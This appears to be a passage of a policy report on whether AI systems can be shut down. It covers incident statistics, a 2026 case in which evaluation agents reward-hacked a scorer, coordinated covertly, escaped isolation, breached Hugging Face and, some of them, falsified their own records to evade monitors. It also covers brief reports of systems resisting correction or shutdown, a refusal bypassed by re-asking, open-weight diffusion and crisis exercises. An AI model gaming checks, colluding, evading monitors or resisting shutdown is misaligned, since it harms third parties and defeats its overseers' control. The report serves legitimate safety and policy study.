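Claude and Codex gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Because "nothing" is so often the answer to the first question, two coders who were guessing would also agree much of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

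κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. The first figure implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. Perez points out that kappa can be low even when raters often agree if most cases fall into one category, which is more true of the first question than the second.

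The share of incidents without a stop is fairly reliable. It was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and Perez left unchanged. It would have been about 86% across the whole set if he had resolved the disputed cases the other way. The division between legal and technical gaps is much less reliable, and there is no measure of how well the models agreed on it. Two models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

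### More autonomous systems

Perez counts self-driving cars, patrolling robots and software agents as agentic systems. These systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for tools with no autonomy. The difference remains when he controls for the type of harm. But only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, so the 32% represents 38 stops. The models also had more trouble judging how autonomous a system was than what had stopped it.

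Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that the machines may be more dangerous. The kinds of system involved also seem a likely explanation. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents caused physical harm, and many of the systems were cars or robots. A robotaxi has a known operator, usually needs a permit and is easy to find. A software agent on a rented server has none of these features. Such agents are rare in the database, accounting for only six of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing.

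Cases of systems resisting being stopped are rarer still, and Perez found two. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is a clear case of a system acting to avoid a shutdown, and a persistent fault would explain Grok's behaviour just as well. In laboratory tests, models fail to comply with shutdown at very different rates in contrived and ordinary settings, so the tests show that resistance is possible but not how often to expect it.

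### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, without some of the safeguards that OpenAI's products have. Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and some agents reached the internet.

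In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so even a successful attack would not have improved their results.

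According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a few agents that refused to take part and some that tried to stop the transfer of private data. These refusals made little difference, since over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began took part in it.

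The attack happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The attack is therefore strong evidence of what such agents can do, but a poor guide to how often customers' agents will behave this way.

### Who stopped the attack

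Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents lost access on July 13. When Hugging Face announced the attack three days later, it had already reported it to the police but still didn't know which model was responsible or who was running that model.

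Chance may have helped to limit the attack on Hugging Face. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Activity against the company then fell sharply, a day before it cut off access. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, an account by the IT firm noze, reports that the investigators suspected an external process had terminated the agents, because they found no sign that the agents shared a deadline. If those runs had continued, the attack would have been better organised on its last day.

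Hugging Face protected itself without shutting down any models. It had no power over OpenAI's computers, where agents kept working. Between July 13 and July 19, some of them gained administrator access to a cluster of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. Part of that later activity involved agents that ran on a different internal model and used material earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

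Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help reconstruct the attack. Its staff first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which they said would usually take days. A ban on open-weight models could leave defenders unable to do this, unless the developers of hosted models exempted trusted security teams from such safeguards.

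### How long it took to find the source

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the evaluation, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

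On July 17, after reading about the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI started an investigation that led OpenAI to discover its own involvement. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

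The companies identified the source seven days after the attack ended and nine days after the first break-in. Until then, even a government with full power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to send the order to. The June export-control letter worked quickly partly because everyone knew who ran Fable 5.

Once OpenAI knew, it still took more than a week to shut everything down. It blocked the evaluation on July 20. By July 23 staff reported that they had stopped all work using that family of research models, and on July 25 OpenAI halted all training and inference related to the model that had led the attack. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut it down. OpenAI owned the models, controlled the machines and had strong reason to hurry, yet its list of running copies was incomplete. This suggests that finding every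 copy of a hosted model may be harder than outsiders would expect.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported. In late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It also changed how it responds to signs that a model is misbehaving:

- Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and their actions. OpenAI now requires this for all training by trial and error, and all evaluations, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
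- The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.
- The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm before pausing the activity applies to the most serious alerts and starts with the page.
- A new protocol will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

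In August, OpenAI was still building a tool to halt evaluations across the whole company and a system to end them automatically if nobody responds to an alert. It wants severe problems to eventually trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof that applied on June 27. Staff correctly traced that day's alert to a real evaluation, so it was not a false alarm. If they had rated it as serious, the new rule would have required them to pause the run. But a pause alone might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations in early July, then restarted them without understanding that the agents had been cooperating. Clear rules about who approves a restart, and on what evidence, may matter more than the deadline for stopping.

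Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read over a thousand unredacted transcripts with the help of AI. However, OpenAI chose the period they examined, which ended on July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or the later intrusion into its systems. Much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they had were successfully falsifying parts of their own records, mostly in small tests, so a monitor that relies on such records could miss the activity it is meant to detect.

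METR wants independent investigators to have much deeper access after incidents like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would include searching a developer's training data to see how often similar behaviour had occurred. Without that access, incident databases will mostly miss what happens inside AI companies. The July attack became public because its victim was another company, which announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

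## Whether a shutdown still works when models run on many small machines

OpenAI took more than a week in July to find and stop every running copy of one family of research models, even though all of those copies were on computers it controlled. Nobody has a list of the computers that hold an open-weight model, so a government that wanted to shut the model down would have to find the copies itself and could never be sure it had found them all.

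A shutdown can still be useful, because copies outside the big data centres may be too weak, too slow or too few to do much damage. How much it achieves depends on how far those copies lag behind the ones in data centres and on what it would take to cause the harm.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people download the file and some upload it elsewhere. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

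Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one safeguard that stays with the weights, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Reversing it may not even be necessary. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks that AISI's testers gave it, they asked again a few times and it complied.

This permanence is also part of why legitimate users run their own copies. A company that does so can keep its data private, and no provider can change or retire the model it relies on. An order like the June 2026 letter would not have interrupted the company's work.

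Copying is also fast. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download and a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours, so a regulator who acted a day after publication would be too late to prevent the first copies.

### What it takes to run a copy

A computer needs enough memory to hold the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

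Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantisation can reduce this to 4 bits by rounding the parameters, with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming card |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight data-centre chips |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Two such servers |

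The last row uses the size that Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each server in the table has eight Nvidia H200 chips, with about 1,100 GB of memory in total.

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. The research group Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, can run a 4-bit model of about 40 billion parameters if the text stays under roughly 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 tokens for a single answer, which by the same calculation would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters. An agent on a long task therefore needs a smaller model or has to keep discarding earlier text.

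Many of the largest models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the model might need any of its parameters for the next token. Sparse designs make large models cheaper to run in a data centre, but they don't make them small enough to fit on a home computer.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The capability lag is how long open-weight models take to reach a level of ability after a frontier model does. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and calculates how long ago the best hosted model was not significantly better. Epoch AI found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025, and the average for January to May 2026 was slightly longer.

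*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures and uses a different index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows daily and then drops when the next strong open-weight model comes out, so a single figure can mislead.

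Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's measurements of task length. AISI, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) each estimate the lag in hacking skills. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 across hacking and other skills.

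| Source | Abilities measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (U.S.) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
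| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 8 months |

The shorter estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones are probably too low. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers of hosted models also keep some of their strongest models private, and these comparisons don't include them.

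Results in the hacking tests depended heavily on the task. AISI gave models 70 short exercises and also put them in simulated company networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched models four months older on the short exercises. In the 32-step network, it kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. AISI tested only a few networks, and none had anyone defending it. Still, a weakness on long tasks would limit what an unsupervised copy could do.

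Z.ai's own tests give a more favorable picture of its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws, and Barry's broader index puts it half a year behind. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, which shows that a developer of open-weight models can hold one back when it sees a danger.

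Open-weight models may take longer to match a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI warned that its figures don't predict when they will match the large advance in hacking that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), then found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, although K3 had impressed developers on other work. People who had only open-weight models therefore probably couldn't reproduce the more advanced skills of Mythos 5 when the June order took it offline.

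### What a gaming card can do

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about 7 months on exams in science and general knowledge, but 12.4 months on a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Small models may have been tuned for the exams, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a user would notice.

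That finding is now old, and the gap on difficult tasks may be wider. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best model able to run on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on a general index, while the best able to run on one server scored 10 points below. In the talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around late 2027. When GLM-5.2 came out, its hacking skills were four months behind the frontier, at the level of February 2026. If Osman is right, a home computer would reach that level almost two years after the best models did.

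Company servers, rather than gaming computers, are probably the biggest obstacle to a shutdown. A server with eight data-centre chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars and fits in an ordinary equipment rack. Thousands of businesses and universities can afford one, and it can run a model a few months behind the most advanced ones.

### Distillation and falling prices

Small models improve partly through distillation, which means training on answers from larger models. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 47% on a set of difficult science questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version trained on answers from its much larger R1 model. This version scored 62% and still fits on a gaming graphics card. The same month, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere got a similar model to about 60% using only a thousand worked answers from a Google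 model.

Shutting down the large model stops further distillation but does not affect answers people have already collected. Distillation may copy some skills better than others, which The Decoder offers as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because a hosted model that refuses to write attack code provides few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on hosted models slow the spread of dangerous skills even to models without safeguards.

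The price of a given level of ability is also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold a year. An ability that only a well-funded group can afford when it appears may be cheap by the time open-weight models have it.

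These are prices for hosted services, which spread the cost of their chips over many customers and may sell at a loss, so a person running a model at home gets only part of the saving. But the open-weight models in AISI's tests were already cheap. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

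### How long a frontier-only shutdown would last

Soon after the June order, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security) that a ban on one model "only serves to delay the problem for a short while". He assumed that other frontier models were at most a few months behind and open-weight models less than a year behind, and later measurements fit those estimates.

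Schneier also pointed to the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and divides up its work. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few Mythos hacking results that outsiders could check. Building a harness doesn't require a data centre, so people could keep improving harnesses during a shutdown of frontier models. Most measurements of the lag leave out the effect of better harnesses. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

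METR's pace gives a rough idea of what the delay would be worth. Suppose a government shut down every frontier model and stopped its developers from building more, but left open-weight developers alone. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months and open-weight models are L months behind, then:

frontier horizon ÷ open-weight horizon = 2^(L/d)

Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag the best public models by 4.4 months, and METR estimates that the length of tasks models can manage doubles every 3.6 months. Together, these figures imply that the best public models can manage tasks about 2.3 times as long as open-weight models can. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so open-weight models would manage about 12 hours. The shutdown would therefore remove only the ability to do tasks between 12 and 27 hours long, since open-weight models could already do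 the shorter ones.

How long it withheld them would depend on how fast the followers kept improving:

time until they catch up = L × (their doubling time after the shutdown ÷ their doubling time before it)

| Lag | Open-weight horizon on the day of the shutdown | Catch-up time at the old pace | Catch-up time at half the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months | 15 hours | 3.1 months | 6.2 months |
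| 4.4 months | 12 hours | 4.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 6.5 months | 8 hours | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 8 months | 6 hours | 8 months | 16 months |

Only the 4.4-month lag comes from measurements of task length, so the other rows are illustrations. All of them assume that the followers had been keeping pace with the frontier.

Followers would probably slow down, because they could no longer distil new frontier models and would have to discover for themselves which methods work. Schneier describes developers rushing to build better harnesses after Mythos showed what was possible. Without new models like that, followers would have less to imitate and would face less competition.

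On the other hand, customers who lost their frontier models would take their money to open-weight developers and the companies that host their models. Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for hosted models over the same data. This suggests that open-weight developers have some momentum, but catching up is easier than leading, and the estimate doesn't show how fast they would progress without a frontier to follow. Nobody has been able to measure that, because frontier development has never stopped.

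Schneier thinks a delay would be useful only if the world used it to agree on a response, and he sees no institution that could arrange that agreement. That seems too pessimistic about short delays. AISI treats the lag before attackers have similar models as time for defenders to fix software with the strongest hosted ones. But this works only if defenders keep their access, and the June order took Mythos 5 away from them too.

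Defenders would also have to get fixes to users quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so finding more flaws during a shutdown helps little if users stay unprotected for weeks.

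### What removing 99% of the copies achieves

Suppose 1,000 computers are running a dangerous open-weight model and the authorities have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that no copy survives is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. But if the computers are equally powerful, the operation would remove 99% of the model's computing power. It would almost certainly fail to eradicate the model but would still suppress nearly all of its activity.

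Better enforcement doesn't easily close this gap. Even a 50% chance of stopping every running copy would require the authorities to miss fewer than one computer in 1,400. They would also have to find stored copies. A file on a disconnected drive uses almost no electricity and sends no traffic, so nobody would detect it until somebody loaded it again.

In practice, failures would not be independent. If every copy takes instructions from one server, seizing that server might stop them all. If ten of the computers are in a country that refuses to cooperate, those ten will survive no matter how thorough the police are elsewhere.

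The survivors can also multiply. If the number of running copies grows by a factor g between one round of removals and the next, and each round removes a share p, the total shrinks only if:

g × (1 − p) < 1

If the authorities removed 99% of the copies in each round (p = 0.99), the number would keep falling as long as the remaining copies multiplied less than a hundredfold before the next round. If they removed only half, the remaining copies could keep their numbers steady by doubling. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that the main way to halt a system that replicates is to remove or protect the resources it grows on. For a large model those resources are suitable chips, which are much harder to acquire than another copy of the file. More drastic measures against a spreading system would damage the networks that everyone else uses.

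Whether suppression is enough depends on the harm. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a 99% reduction would have left seven. Seven agents could still have broken in somewhere, but they would have searched far fewer routes and left Hugging Face with less to clean up. Large fraud campaigns and automated AI research also need many copies working at once, so cutting the available computing power reduces the danger roughly in proportion.

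Other harms require only a single copy. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs one model that will answer questions, so removing the other 999 copies would not stop them. The same is true of an attacker who needs one working exploit. A shutdown can prevent these harms only if it happens before anyone publishes the weights, which makes it a decision about whether to release the model.

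### Why large sites still matter

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread the ability to use them on a large scale. Running a strong model for many users or agents takes specialised chips, which are mostly in central clusters and cost more than most people can afford, so governments can still intervene by cutting off access to those chips.

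Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI providers, had open weights. If the law allowed it, a government could order the hosts to drop a particular model, and most of these users would lose access to it that day. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the most common difficulty with open models was the cost of computing, which 27% named.

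Someone who lost a host might also struggle to find another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for inference seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A criminal group could afford 700 long hacking attempts with GLM-5.2, which would cost about $32,000 at the price AISI calculated, but only if a company were willing to sell it the service. Buying enough servers to do the same work privately would cost far more and leave a trail of invoices and electricity bills.

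Small copies are less capable as well as slower. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American hosted models. A version that fits on a gaming card would be weaker still. These limits don't protect against a patient person with one good server, but they do mean that shutting down large sites could remove most of the world's capacity to run capable agents.

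### Training without a data centre

Shutting down large sites might be less effective if people could train and run strong models on scattered computers. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several of its own sites, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge. With decentralised training, a government would have no company to order to stop.

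In both methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Combining them used to require very fast connections, but newer algorithms cut the communication needed by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, this way, using chips on several continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

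Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run a model with no obvious place to intervene. If one computer drops out, the network reorganises and keeps running, and another computer can take its place. They add that no training system had become fully decentralised by 2025, and that people working on such systems had recognised the lack of an off switch but had not solved it.

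The runs have since grown. By spring 2026, a network called Templar had trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using computers that participants contributed over the internet. Training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 needed, but about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro and less than a hundredth of its rough estimate for GPT-5.

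Decentralised training therefore looks like a real but distant threat to shutdowns. Even Prime Intellect trained its larger INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips in 2025. Kryś and colleagues expect the biggest companies to stay ahead because they can adopt the same algorithms and have far more chips. For now, anyone trying to escape a shutdown would do much better to download a model that a well-funded company has already trained.

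Running a large model on scattered computers is possible too, but slow. Holding the 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 would take at least 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each. If those cards were in different homes, every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each handover took 30 milliseconds, the model would produce one token every 1.3 seconds and take over 20 minutes to write a thousand. The network could work on many requests at once, so its total output might be decent, but the delay would hamper an attack that depended on quick reactions.

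### What came back after Napster and the botnets

For over two decades, authorities have been trying to shut down software that runs on many people's computers. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but it kept the index of who had which song on its own servers. Record companies won a court order against it, and the service went offline in July 2001. Its successors relied less on a central index, and the research firm Webnoize estimated that people downloaded more files through four of them together in August 2001 than through Napster at its peak.

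Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are a closer comparison to a harmful agent. In April 2011, U.S. authorities took over the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet and used their own server to tell the malware on infected American computers to stop. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Signals from infected American computers fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in about ten days, which gave antivirus companies time to update their products.

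Police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, another botnet, in January 2021. That April they used the botnet's own update system to delete the malware from victims' computers. Emotet came back in November with the help of Trickbot, a separate botnet. Microsoft had attacked Trickbot the year before and reported eliminating 94% of its critical infrastructure. The surviving part was enough to rebuild Trickbot and later to revive Emotet.

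| Target | What the authorities or courts cut off | What came back, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Napster (2001) | The central index | Rivals with more downloads within about a month |
| LimeWire, a later file-sharing program (2010) | The company's support and distribution | A modified version within weeks |
| Coreflood (2011) | Control servers and web addresses | No major revival |
| GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet (2014) | Links between infected computers, and backup addresses | A new, much smaller version after about five weeks |
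| Trickbot (2020) | Most control servers | Active again within weeks |
| Emotet (2021) | Control servers, then the malware itself | A new version after ten months |

The GameOver Zeus botnet is an encouraging case because investigators disrupted it even though it had no central server to seize. They fed the infected computers false information about their peers, which cut the computers off from the criminals controlling them. A peer-to-peer network is harder to stop, but investigators can still disable most of it by exploiting a flaw in how its computers find one another.

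An infected computer in any of these botnets could do little without instructions, whereas a copy of an AI model on a private server is complete and can work for whoever owns the server. An operation like the one against Coreflood could disrupt agents that coordinate through a shared message board, as those in the July attack did, but it could not disrupt a thousand people each running their own copy.

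The owners' attitudes differ as well. Most victims of a botnet want the malware gone and will install an update that removes it. People who download a model's weights have chosen to have them, as Napster's users chose their music. Cheap legal services eventually drew many listeners away from file sharing, and good hosted models may draw away most people who run their own models. But hosted models would not attract someone who wants a model that nobody can monitor.

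## Crisis exercises and studies of last-resort shutdowns

As far as anyone knows, no AI system has spread around the world against its makers' will. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. In July, agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, but the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's computers. Bonifacic (2026) reported in October, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that Anthropic expects self-replicating AI soon. For now, the evidence about stopping such a system comes from role-playing exercises and engineering estimates.

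### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The best-documented exercise comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. RAND designed it to take two hours, with 10 to 16 players and no preparation. The players act as the National Security Council's cabinet-level committee, which advises the U.S. president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

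In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

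The players' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second.

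RAND's facilitators told the players the source of the attack after a week. In the real attack in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to identify the source. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

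Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was behind the attack, because the agents had already spread so far. RAND's designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the players' pessimism is weak evidence about the chance of stopping agents before they spread.

### What the players were missing

| Missing capability | What players wanted it for |
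|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown of robots, vehicles and control systems | Stopping infected machines without switching off everything else |
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks | Finding out who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident |
| Ways to deter other countries | Preventing China or others from exploiting the crisis |
| Means of attacking the agents | Striking back, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons |
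| Trusted communications | Coordinating if the agents had compromised ordinary networks |
| Backups for finance, food and health care | Restarting services that were beyond repair |
| A back channel to China | Building familiarity with the threat before a crisis |

The first of these capabilities is the closest to a kill switch, and the players doubted that the government had it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines in case an attacker had taken over the software, while others worried about how such switches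 would affect security and civil rights.

The players also wanted written plans for shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, cooperating with other countries, continuing AI research to develop new defences, and fighting an opponent that exists mainly as software. In two of the runs, they disagreed sharply about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

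### How far to trust an exercise

Exercises like RAND's are good at exposing missing plans. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials. If people with that experience can't say which systems they would shut down first, the gap is probably real. They can also reveal disagreements that officials would do better to settle in advance, such as the one about civilians.

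RAND's exercise can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose the scenario. It is also weak evidence of what leaders would do, since players in a two-hour game don't face the political, financial or personal losses that leaders might, and two-thirds of the players were analysts rather than officials. The four runs weren't exact repeats, because RAND adjusted the scenario between them. Every player was on the American side, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would have cooperated. An exercise described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* did include players representing China, so the American side had to deal with priorities other than its own.

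Newer exercises with more officials have found some of the same gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The government also cannot independently test the model and must rely on the developer's account of the risks.

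In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government loses its leverage over the first developer, since restricting FlowGPT no longer keeps those capabilities from criminals. The designers of this exercise had also decided in advance that shutting down one hosted model would not be enough, but measurements of how quickly open-weight models catch up make that turn fairly realistic. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one.

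A shutdown may also be irrelevant by the time leaders meet. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), another report in RAND's series, describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. Switching off the model that designed the virus would not stop it from spreading.

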